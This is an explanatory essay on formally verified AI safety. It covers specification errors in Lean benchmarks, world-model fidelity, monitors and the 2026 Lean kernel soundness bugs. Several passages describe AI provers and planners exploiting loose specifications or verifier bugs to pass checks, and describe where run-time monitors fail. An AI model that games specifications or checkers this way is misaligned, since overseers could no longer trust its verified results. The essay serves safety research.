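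A vacuity check asks whether any system could fail the specification, and whether the conditions under which it applies can ever occur. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem that fails the second check in CombiBench, a set of problems for testing AI theorem provers. The problem concerned the smallest number with a certain repeating property, so its formal version assumed that no smaller number had the property. But it was easy to prove in Lean, from the definition given, that smaller numbers did have it. The assumptions contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

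Computers can find many such faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on 13 released versions of five problem sets, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the checkers also produced a machine-verifiable certificate that the statement was unprovable or vacuous. The versions overlap, so these counts aren't error rates.

Finally, two teams can write specifications independently and compare them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by generating cases where two candidate specifications differ. For the robot, the AI would search for a plan that one rule permits and the other forbids. A plan for a building with two workers would reveal the confusion between "any" and "every".

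Theorems are harder to compare because any two true statements imply each other. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) imagine a translator who turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both are true, so someone could assume each statement in turn and prove the other without using the assumption. Lean would accept this as a proof that the two are equivalent. *SemantEq* (2026) describes a tool that guards against this by checking that every part of the finished proof uses the assumed statement. Even a genuine equivalence shows only that the two teams agree, and both may have overlooked the same harm.

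### Sound proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematics is a good place to study specification adequacy because little else can go wrong. Proving a theorem about numbers doesn't require a model of the physical world. People have found bugs in Lean's kernel, but none of the following cases depends on one.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading statement. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, p and q. Karazoupis replaced the equation p + q = n with p + q − n = 0. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so any subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. Using 3 for both primes therefore meets the condition for every n. When n is 20, for example, 3 + 3 − 20 gives 0. Six kernel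 checks correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and 3 + 3 was the wrong total for all but one. More kernel checks would not have helped, because they would all have used the same faulty statement.

Gaps between a formal result and the headline claim also arise without any intent to mislead. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to the Xena post, 290 results have such code, and in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came "with a Lean proof" could easily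 assume that its main theorem had been formally proved.

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) found a similar gap in a ten-part project to prove that computers can break a long-standing speed barrier in multiplying whole numbers. Five parts were marked "Proved", with nothing left to fill in, but two of them covered only special cases in which a constant was fixed. The other three established the full claim. In a separate session on an open part of the project, an AI model produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none made progress on the target statement.

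The largest of these checks on finished proofs is an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, examined 635 proofs that two AI systems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, had produced for miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems. Their software runs four checks:

- It looks for placeholders and extra axioms that a proof relies on.
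- It looks for proof methods that the auditors have banned.
- It searches for counterexamples to the formal statement.
- It scores how closely the formal statement matches the problem in words.

All 635 proofs passed the kernel-level check, although 11 of Kimina's 197 passed only on the assumption that Lean's compiler is also correct. The statements were more open to question than the proofs, because the comparison with the original wording flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items in the test half of miniF2F as mismatched. That figure is an estimate, since the software compares the meanings of sentences statistically. It is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that expert annotators had found, which supports the overall figure but doesn't show that the software flagged the right statements. Yang and colleagues also found that the "released proofs" of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were just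 the problem statements with placeholders instead of proofs.

Errors are even more common in first drafts written by AI. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites FormalMATH, a large collection of formal problems. Its makers rejected 60.7% of the statements that Lean had accepted as well formed, because those statements had the wrong meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of AI provers normally supply the formal statement. A high score on these tests is therefore no evidence that a system can write the statement itself.

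Reading every statement carefully would catch most of these errors, but some statements are very long. According to the Xena post, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. A reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to know what that proof establishes, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones.

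The author thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against some errors. If the definitions had left a group off the list, the statement would have been false and the proof would have failed. But if one definition had let in too many groups, the theorem would have been easier to prove, and the proof would still have succeeded.

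### What SWE-Proof takes on trust

People usually state what they want from ordinary software in a plain-English bug report, not in a precise mathematical statement like Goldbach's conjecture. For each of 500 bugs, Ma and colleagues built a formal specification, a corrected program and a proof that the program meets the specification. Their central claim is that if a program passes this verification, the matching Python code will fix the bug.

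Ma and colleagues name two points where the claim depends on trust. First, the proof uses short formal descriptions of existing functions that the new code calls, and those descriptions have to be true. Second, the program in the proof must behave like the Python code that people run, because the verifiers can't check the repository's code directly. They test both points by running the code on many inputs and by asking AI reviewers to find counterexamples. For two of their three verification languages, the test relies on a Python translation written by an AI agent, and they treat this translation as the weakest part of the guarantee.

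Neither trust point concerns whether the specification matches the bug report. Ma and colleagues discuss that question separately and accept that no guarantee is possible. For their central claim, they partly avoid the problem by counting a bug as fixed when the code passes a set of hidden tests. But tests are also an incomplete record of what people want. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the bugs. When AI reviewers searched for further inputs on which its fixes behaved differently from the known correct ones, the figure fell to 58.2%.

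Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its average score on the hidden tests across the three languages from 85.0% to 95.1%. Asking it to write its own specification made almost no difference. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by AI reviewers, mainly because 42.5% omitted some of the behaviour the bug report called for. Only about 4% would have accepted a faulty version of the functions they did cover.

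Testing with small alterations, such as changing an operator, can show whether a specification is strict enough about the code it covers, but it can't reveal a function that the specification leaves out altogether. Tests of the robot at 0.6 metres per second might give the engineers great confidence in the speed rule, but they would learn nothing about crates from those tests.

### The argument from translation

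Bastounis and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on AI to translate written proofs into Lean, because a successful Lean proof may provide no support for the written one. The AI system usually keeps trying until Lean accepts something, so it can repair a bad argument or replace it with another along the way.

In one example, a written proof factorises x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true, but the written argument was still wrong.

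Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct.

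This part of the argument matters to mathematicians, who want to learn from a proof as well as know that its conclusion is true, but it matters much less for a safety guarantee. If the checker has a valid proof that the robot obeys the speed rule, the rule holds in the world model even if the planner's explanation is nonsense. The mismatch between the explanation and the proof would matter if engineers relied on the explanation for something else, such as predicting whether the proof would still hold after a change of brakes.

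Mistakes in translating definitions are more serious, because they change the theorem itself. Bastounis and colleagues describe a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution. The equation always has a solution, so there is no such n. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation still compiles, and proofs that use it are about a number that doesn't exist. A similar convention, that any number divided by 0 is 0, could ruin a safety rule. Suppose a rule required a robot's speed divided by its distance from a person to stay below some limit. At the moment of impact the distance would be 0, so the formula would give 0 and the collision would satisfy the rule.

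Bastounis and colleagues also use a theorem about equations in whole numbers to show that no algorithm can decide, for every definition of this kind, whether the number exists. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. This rules out a translator that handles every text correctly, but a translator could avoid this mistake by translating only after proving that the number exists and declining otherwise. It would decline some good texts, but Bastounis and colleagues themselves say that a faithful translator must sometimes refrain. Engineers can also choose definitions that avoid the problem, just as people often prove that a particular program will eventually stop even though no algorithm can decide this for every program.

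Their practical evidence is more worrying than the theorem. In 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but a Lean user who examined that book couldn't find one formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI systems.

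Ammanamanchi and colleagues had mixed results with AI reviewers too. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded, caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Such a reviewer can help people decide what to read first. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool with a similar purpose. The tool finds the Lean statement that best matches a theorem in a paper and separately checks whether the Lean proof depends on a placeholder.

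### When the goal is to prevent harm

In these mathematical cases, people can settle a dispute about a formal statement by comparing it with something fairly definite, such as Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians agree on. Nothing comparable exists for "the system does no harm". Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about its edge cases. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may also depend on many facts about the recipient.

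This problem affects some of the checks less than others. A computer can still determine whether a rule is vacuous, or whether two rules classify a plan differently, because both tasks involve only formal objects. But someone then has to decide which rule is right. Testing with faulty systems likewise requires agreement about what counts as faulty. Two experts might understand the speed rule the same way and still disagree about whether it should prevent a worker from being startled.

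Small errors can also matter more in a safety specification than in a theorem, because a planner that searches hard may exploit them, as with the tall stacks of crates. This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure that normally tracks what people care about tends to stop doing so once someone optimises for it. The law applies to slightly wrong numbers as well as to loopholes. Suppose the speed limit is 0.5 metres per second, but a collision can injure someone at any speed above 0.45. The error will seldom matter if the robot usually passes people at about 0.2, but a planner rewarded for speed will drive just below 0.5 whenever it passes someone.

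Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be very accurate if the system is good at optimising. They also require that the system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. That helps when the specification is the only target, but the warehouse planner is also scored on moving crates, and it can raise that score by going right up to the limit the specification sets.

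Aristotle's proof of the Erdős problem was a harmless example of the same effect. Aristotle was searching for any proof of the formal statement, and the missing condition allowed an easy one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that this also makes AI provers good at finding errors in specifications. In another Erdős problem, the formal version required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. Engineers could look for errors in the warehouse planner's specification in the same way, by running the planner in a simulation before deployment and studying its highest-scoring plans. If the simulation included loads that could topple, plans with tall stacks of crates would probably be among them.

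Dalrymple and colleagues argue that many useful guarantees don't require a general definition of harm. Their examples are a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Engineers can also write conservative rules, which are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. For example, the robot could stop whenever anyone entered its aisle, which would make the difference between 0.45 and 0.5 irrelevant. Sometimes the whole system is easier to specify than one of its parts. Engineers can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

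This is a good reply for tasks where people can describe the harm as a specific physical event, as long as nobody assumes the guarantee covers more than it does. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list might still make a dangerous one that isn't on it. Conservative rules give a margin for error in the harms they address, but they can omit others. For example, a robot that stops whenever someone enters its aisle might stop in front of a fire exit.

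The reply is weakest for general-purpose assistants. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are harder to write for more open-ended tasks, but they add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. If they are right about this, the difficulty is no reason to prefer those approaches, but it still limits how much a proof about such an assistant can guarantee.

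## World-model fidelity and proofs about the wrong environment

Even a perfect speed rule protects the warehouse workers only if the brakes, the floor and the people behave in ways the world model allows. The engineers doubted this premise more than any other, giving it a doubt of 0.05.

Let M be the set of sequences of events that the model allows, and R the set of those that could really happen in the warehouse. A valid proof shows that everything in M obeys the rule, so the real robot obeys it too if M contains everything in R. World-model fidelity is this coverage, R ⊆ M. Only the quantities in the specification have to match. The speed rule mentions speeds and distances, so the model can leave out water if it allows every speed that a wet floor could cause. A model that uses probabilities allows a set of distributions, which must include the true one.

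### Allowing more than really happens

The safest way to make a world model cover everything that can happen is to let it include some impossible behavior as well. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation. The proof must then cover the extra cases too, and if the model allows too much, useful systems become impossible to prove safe.

To slow from 2 metres per second to 0.5, the robot needs 0.94 metres if the world model assumes a deceleration of at least 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1.88 metres if the model assumes at least 1, and 18.75 metres if it assumes at least 0.1. If the model includes the possibility of a floor with no friction, no distance is enough, and the checker will reject any plan that exceeds 0.5 metres per second where the robot might meet someone. The engineers could then be almost certain of the world model, but the robot would be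 very slow. Their doubt of 0.05 is therefore partly a choice, since they could lower it by accepting worse performance.

People are the hardest part of the warehouse to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to understand, and they suggest using nondeterminism instead. The model lists a set of things a person might do, without predicting which is likely, and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. Suppose the model lets a worker walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot takes 0.75 seconds to slow down, and in that time the worker could come 1.5 metres closer, so the robot must start braking when they are 4.44 metres apart, instead of the 2.94 metres that would be enough if the worker stood still.

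This works less well for people who read what an AI system writes, because nobody knows how to limit what a persuasive message might lead someone to do. Nora Ammann's essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes limiting the message instead. The system would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. One commenter asked how much economically valuable work has answers of this kind, and another pointed out that the time a system takes to reply can also carry information.

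### Errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how doubt about a model affects a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps. The policy is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

At each step, the model is right with probability at least 1 − ε, given that it was right at every earlier step. The probability that it is right for all n steps is therefore at least (1 − ε)^n. This is only a lower bound on the probability of avoiding harm, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm.

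With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.37. With ε = 0.000001, it is about 0.99. A robot that chooses an action ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. Over a year of 250 eight-hour days, it would take 72 million steps, and a bound of 0.99 would require an ε of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

In the formula, ε must bound the probability of an error at each step, given that there has been none so far. A plain error rate per step is not enough, because it doesn't determine how the errors are spread across runs. With a rate of 0.0001 over 10,000 steps, every run could contain exactly one error, so the model would never be right throughout a run. If the errors were independent, it would be right throughout about 37% of runs. If each run lasted a day, and the floor were wet all day on one day in 10,000 and dry otherwise, all the errors would fall on the wet day and the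 model would be right throughout 99.99% of days.

One suggested remedy is to deploy a system for a short period and verify it again before the next one. This makes each proof easier, and with ε = 0.0001 the bound for 100 steps is 0.99. But over a hundred such periods the bound falls back to 0.37, unless people use what they observe in each period to correct the model.

Engineers could estimate ε by testing the model's predictions. If a model makes no errors in N independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/N. Showing that ε is below 0.000001 therefore takes about 3 million trials without an error. Doing the same for the ε for a year of driving would take about 21 billion trials, or nearly 70 years of continuous driving at ten steps a second. Even these counts assume independent trials, and successive steps on the same floor are not independent.

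Another source of ε is Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over many candidate models and updates it as data come in. The engineers could take ε from the probability of the candidates in which their guarantee fails. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the exact calculation is usually intractable, though approximations improve with more computing power. But even with more computing power, the method gives no weight to a possibility that none of the candidates includes.

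Both kinds of estimate can fail when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, which would make a safety record from earlier years less reliable. They add that powerful AI will create new situations, so engineers should assume conditions will change. Models learned from data are especially likely to fail, because many of them make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations unlike their training.

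Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot shows how useful a learned model can be without any such bound. Its developers trained it entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which they approximated with three extra springs. According to Ammann, this was good enough to beat most human players, but the approximation has no certified limit on its error. Winning matches doesn't establish such a limit, so there is no ε to put into the formula.

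### Two protocols that failed after a proof

An estimate based on past errors is even less reliable when someone is looking for the next error. Two well-documented cases involve security protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages that computers use to identify each other and agree on keys.

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 meant to let two network users confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Alice but only Alice can decrypt it. Alice sends Bob her name and a nonce, a random number used in a single run, encrypted for Bob. Bob sends back her nonce and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. She then returns Bob's nonce, encrypted for him. Only Bob could have read the first message and only Alice could have read his reply, so each seems entitled to conclude that they are talking to the other.

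In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Roger Needham analysed the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol in what became known as BAN logic, a set of rules for working out what each participant may believe after each message. Other researchers took the result as a proof that the protocol was correct. In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) showed how an intruder could impersonate one participant to another without breaking any encryption.

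The intruder, Ivan, is an ordinary user of the network, and the attack begins when Alice starts a session with him. She sends him her nonce, and he passes it on to Bob under her name. Bob replies with her nonce and his own, encrypted for Alice. Ivan can't read this reply, but he forwards it to Alice, who is expecting such a reply from him. She decrypts it and sends Bob's nonce back to Ivan, encrypted so that he can read it. Ivan returns the nonce to Bob, who then believes he is talking to Alice. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Ivan can ask it to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his.

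The BAN analysis allowed for hostile outsiders but, as Burrows and his colleagues said, did not try to cover untrustworthy participants. On the real network, an honest user could talk to a dishonest one, and their model did not include that case. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, calls the analysis "an incorrect proof", which is fair if it was supposed to show that the protocol was safe on an open network. It can still be valid as a derivation about honest participants, and the mistake was to rely on it where some participants were dishonest.

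In his second paper, Lowe used FDR, a program that searches through every possible sequence of events in a small model. Once the model included an intruder who could take part as a normal user, FDR found the attack. The protocol had been in print for 17 years, and such searches typically took less than two minutes. Lowe repaired the protocol by including Bob's name in Bob's reply, so that Alice would notice that it hadn't come from Ivan. FDR found no attack on the new version in a system with one Alice and one Bob, each taking part in a single run. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one.

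The new proof also had limits, which Lowe listed. It assumes that secret keys stay secret, that the intruder can't guess them, and that nobody can alter an encrypted message without the key. Under an encryption method called cipher block chaining, an intruder can sometimes split an encrypted message into usable pieces, and the proof does not apply where that is possible.

The second case is WPA2, a Wi-Fi security standard. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a key, which they then use to encrypt their traffic. In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues proved that this handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages and replays them, according to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is highly secure as long as no nonce is used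 twice with the same key.

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef showed that an attacker could make devices reuse nonces. Wireless messages often get lost, so the access point resends the third handshake message if it receives no answer. An attacker can collect these repeats and replay them. Each time one arrives, the device reinstalls the same key and resets its nonces to their starting value. The attacker can then decrypt some traffic and, in some cases, forge it.

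The theorem about the handshake concerns the key's secrecy, and it remains true because the attacker never learns the key. The theorem about encryption also remains true, but its condition, that nonces are fresh, no longer holds. Vanhoef notes in his slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, that researchers had proved each part secure but not the combination, and that the proofs did not model retransmission. Neither proof covered what happens to the nonces when a device installs the same key twice.

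Both models omitted ordinary features of their environments, dishonest users in one case and lost radio messages in the other. A good record would not have revealed these omissions. Someone who estimated ε from attacks on the Needham–Schroeder protocol during its first 17 years might have put it close to zero, and the estimate would have been worthless once Lowe's paper appeared.

### Checking the model while the system runs

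A robot that measures its own braking is checking part of its world model as it runs. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such a check from the same model that the safety proof uses. It produces a formula that a computer can evaluate with simple arithmetic, and proves that if two successive sets of measurements satisfy the formula, the model allows the system to go from the first to the second. If they don't satisfy it, a simpler backup controller takes over. A similar formula checks the main controller's commands before they reach the motors.

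For the warehouse robot, part of the formula would require the speed to fall by at least 0.2 metres per second after 0.1 seconds of braking. On the wet floor, the robot slows only from 2 to 1.9 metres per second, so the monitor raises the alarm. But by then the robot is about 0.76 metres from the 2-metre circle around the worker, and it would need 1.68 metres of wet floor to slow to 0.5 metres per second. It still enters the circle at about 1.45 metres per second, as it would have without a monitor. The alarm helps only if it comes while the robot still has room to slow down. If the robot tested its brakes at the start of every aisle, it would detect the slippery floor in time and could allow 1.88 metres for slowing down.

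The black-box simplex architecture, which Ammann describes, builds in this margin. An advanced controller runs the system only while a cautious baseline controller could still bring it back to safety. The verifier checks a couple of steps ahead, and if those steps would take the system beyond the point of recovery, the baseline takes over immediately. This replaces a long proof about a complicated controller with many short ones. The verifier still relies on the world model to predict whether the baseline can recover, so the baseline's braking distance should be based on a more pessimistic figure than the planner's.

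Monitors also miss whatever they don't measure. A Wi-Fi device could have exposed the WPA2 attack by checking locally that it never reused a nonce with the same key. No local check would have helped Bob, because every message he received matched the protocol. Someone would have had to compare his records with Alice's to detect the attack.

### Dickson's critique

In his 2024 critique, the source of the point about Mars landers, Andrew Dickson concludes that formal verification won't soon provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI. Four of his five premises are mainly about world models.

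Dickson argues that because proofs are about symbols, any guarantee about a physical system is about a rough approximation of it, and probably only over a short time. Ammann replies that a rough model can still be sound. This is logically correct, since a guarantee needs R ⊆ M, not R = M. But Dickson can answer that a model of a complicated environment may have to allow so many possibilities that nothing useful follows from it, and only working examples can settle whether this is so.

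Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, offered bridges as an example. Engineers have equations, tables of materials and design rules, and most bridges built by those rules stand for a long time. An AI system could design bridges and prove that each one follows the rules. One critic replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and still build one that falls. Omohundro agreed that current practice would not hold up against powerful adversaries. Bridges are good evidence that sound models of physical things are possible, but weaker evidence that such models would hold up against someone determined to find their gaps.

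The next premise is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. He argues that finding out whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating years of its effects on a whole human body, whereas in 2022 a leading group managed to simulate 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Ammann's answer is an over-approximation. Scientists could check each protein in the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in, rather than try to predict an illness. If no pair could, the virus can't infect anyone. The drawback is that the same test would forbid some helpful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells.

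In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro replies that he had in mind a machine that provably makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. This is much easier to prove, because the world model no longer has to predict what a virus does. But the doubt shifts to the specification, which is only as good as the board's list.

Dickson's other example is misinformation, and the two sides nearly agree on it. A chatbot's answer could end up in a speech or an email to anyone, so nobody knows whose minds the world model would have to include. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

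Dickson also argues that even a perfect model would need impossibly detailed data about the starting conditions. When scientists at Google mapped one-millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes. Ammann replies that only a model that makes exact predictions needs exact data. Omohundro makes a similar point with a weight on a spring. Its total energy stays constant, so one can prove how far it can swing without calculating its path, though one must still know roughly how much energy it started with. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that physics alone can't supply some such facts. For instance, whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which people have to learn by observation.

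The fourth premise is that AI won't help enough until it is too late. Dickson expected AI to become good at proofs but not at building models, and he doubted that systems as capable as human experts would quickly solve problems on which experts had already spent millions of hours. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and look for counterexamples while people check the results. AI has since proved major theorems, which supports the shared forecast that it would become good at proofs. But this is little evidence about how soon AI will help to build good models of the world, which the two sides dispute.

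More generally, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself need accurate predictions. But a system could predict well without anyone being able to extract a model that people can inspect. Its predictions might also be accurate for its own plans but poor elsewhere, so they would not cover everything a proof needs.

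Omohundro goes further and argues from Gödel's completeness theorem that any safety property a system has must have a proof. The theorem shows that a statement follows from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that satisfies them. But a system can be safe in the real world without being safe in every situation its axioms allow. The theorem therefore guarantees a proof only if the axioms are good enough, and Dickson doubts that anyone can get such axioms.

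Dickson's final premise is that nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. This is mostly a hardware problem, and Ammann proposes to address it by combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware.

Together, the replies refute the claim that a proof about an approximation can't establish anything firm about the physical world. They are weaker against the narrower claim that guarantees won't soon cover threats that work through human minds, which Ammann largely concedes. In a comment on her essay, another critic, apparently Zac Hatfield-Dodds, complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important.

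The same comment calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but one that "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but the engineers can be certain of their proof and still have a doubt of 0.05 about the world model it assumes. The monitor tests that assumption. If it catches nine out of ten failures of the model early enough for a reliable backup to act, the remaining doubt falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The specification, with a doubt of 0.01, is then the weakest premise.

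The proof also improves the monitor by showing which readings matter. Without it, the engineers might record the temperature, the battery level and the weight of every crate, but have no particular reason to raise an alarm when the robot slows by 0.1 metres per second instead of 0.2.

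## Verifier soundness and false proofs that pass

A monitor on the warehouse robot can catch errors in the world model but not an invalid proof. If the checker approves a plan that breaks the speed rule, every measurement may agree with the model while the robot drives too fast. The engineers set their doubt about verifier soundness at only 0.00001, 5,000 times lower than their doubt about the world model. That may be reasonable for a checker with a small, heavily studied core, but many verifiers don't have one.

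### Proof kernels

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how someone found the factors.

Proof assistants such as Lean separate finding a proof from checking it. Large, complicated programs, including AI systems, search for a proof and write it out in elementary steps for a small kernel to check. A bug in the search programs may produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the proof itself doesn't check. Because the kernel checks the finished proof, the trusted base can leave out the search programs and stay small.

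The kernel can still fail at several levels. One rule of algebra, for example, lets you divide both sides of an equation by the same number if it isn't 0. If the logic omitted that condition, it would be unsound, because dividing both sides of 1 × 0 = 2 × 0 by 0 would give 1 = 2. If the logic included the condition but the programmer forgot to check it, the kernel program would be unsound. If the programmer wrote the check but the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, left it out, the program that actually runs would be unsound. The runtime, the supporting code that handles things like memory and very large numbers, can cause the same kind of failure.

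There are good grounds for trusting Lean's logic, a form of type theory. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a 1997 result about a closely related theory. One can translate ordinary set theory into that theory, and translate a version of the theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the extended set theory, and mathematicians have studied such set theories for decades without finding a contradiction.

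But such results apply to a written description of the logic, and the software can diverge from it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a project, led by Mario Carneiro, to verify a checker for Lean. Carneiro had published a soundness proof in 2019, but it didn't apply directly to the next version, Lean 4, partly because of how Lean 4 handles nested inductive types (data types such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees). The same feature led to the best-known Lean bug of 2026.

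### The kernel bugs of 2026

For years people found very few bugs that could make Lean accept a false theorem. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this changed in 2026 because AI models became very good at finding bugs.

On 22 July Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, a tool that checks an exported copy of the proof without running the author's code alongside the kernel. Lean's reference manual recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including any AI-generated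 proof that nobody has reviewed.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

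The disproof was invalid and relied on two unrelated bugs, as De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The official kernel omitted a check on nested inductive types. Nanoda performed that check but omitted a different one, and the disproof was constructed to exploit both bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

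On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour later. This bug was more serious than Hulin's because, according to Lean's release notes, an attacker could exploit it even when the user ran comparator. Isolating the kernel had removed hostile code from the trusted base, but the kernel still had to check the proof correctly. Carneiro's checker had the same bug because it copied the official kernel's treatment of these types, and the verification didn't yet cover that part.

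Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, blamed the design of Lean's kernel, arguing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that it contains too much. Isabelle starts from a few basic principles and constructs recursive data types and functions from them outside the kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't introduce a contradiction. This is laborious for the developers, but it leaves less to trust. Paulson also doubted that it was worth storing complete proofs for independent programs to check. He knew of no case where such a program had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

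Evidence against this last point arrived within days. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the official kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more bugs, for which de Moura lists six fixes. Nanoda caught all of them. Selsam found the bugs through a deliberate search, not from false proofs already in circulation, but an attacker could have used some of them. According to the release notes for a later version of Lean, some of the summer's bugs also affected comparator unless the user also ran a checker such as nanoda. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default.

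Paulson's argument about size is harder to answer. De Moura points out that the July bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic, and Breitner thinks people worried too much about the theory of nested types. But Breitner also says this part of the program involves complicated bookkeeping, which made mistakes more likely. A smaller kernel would have contained less of this bookkeeping.

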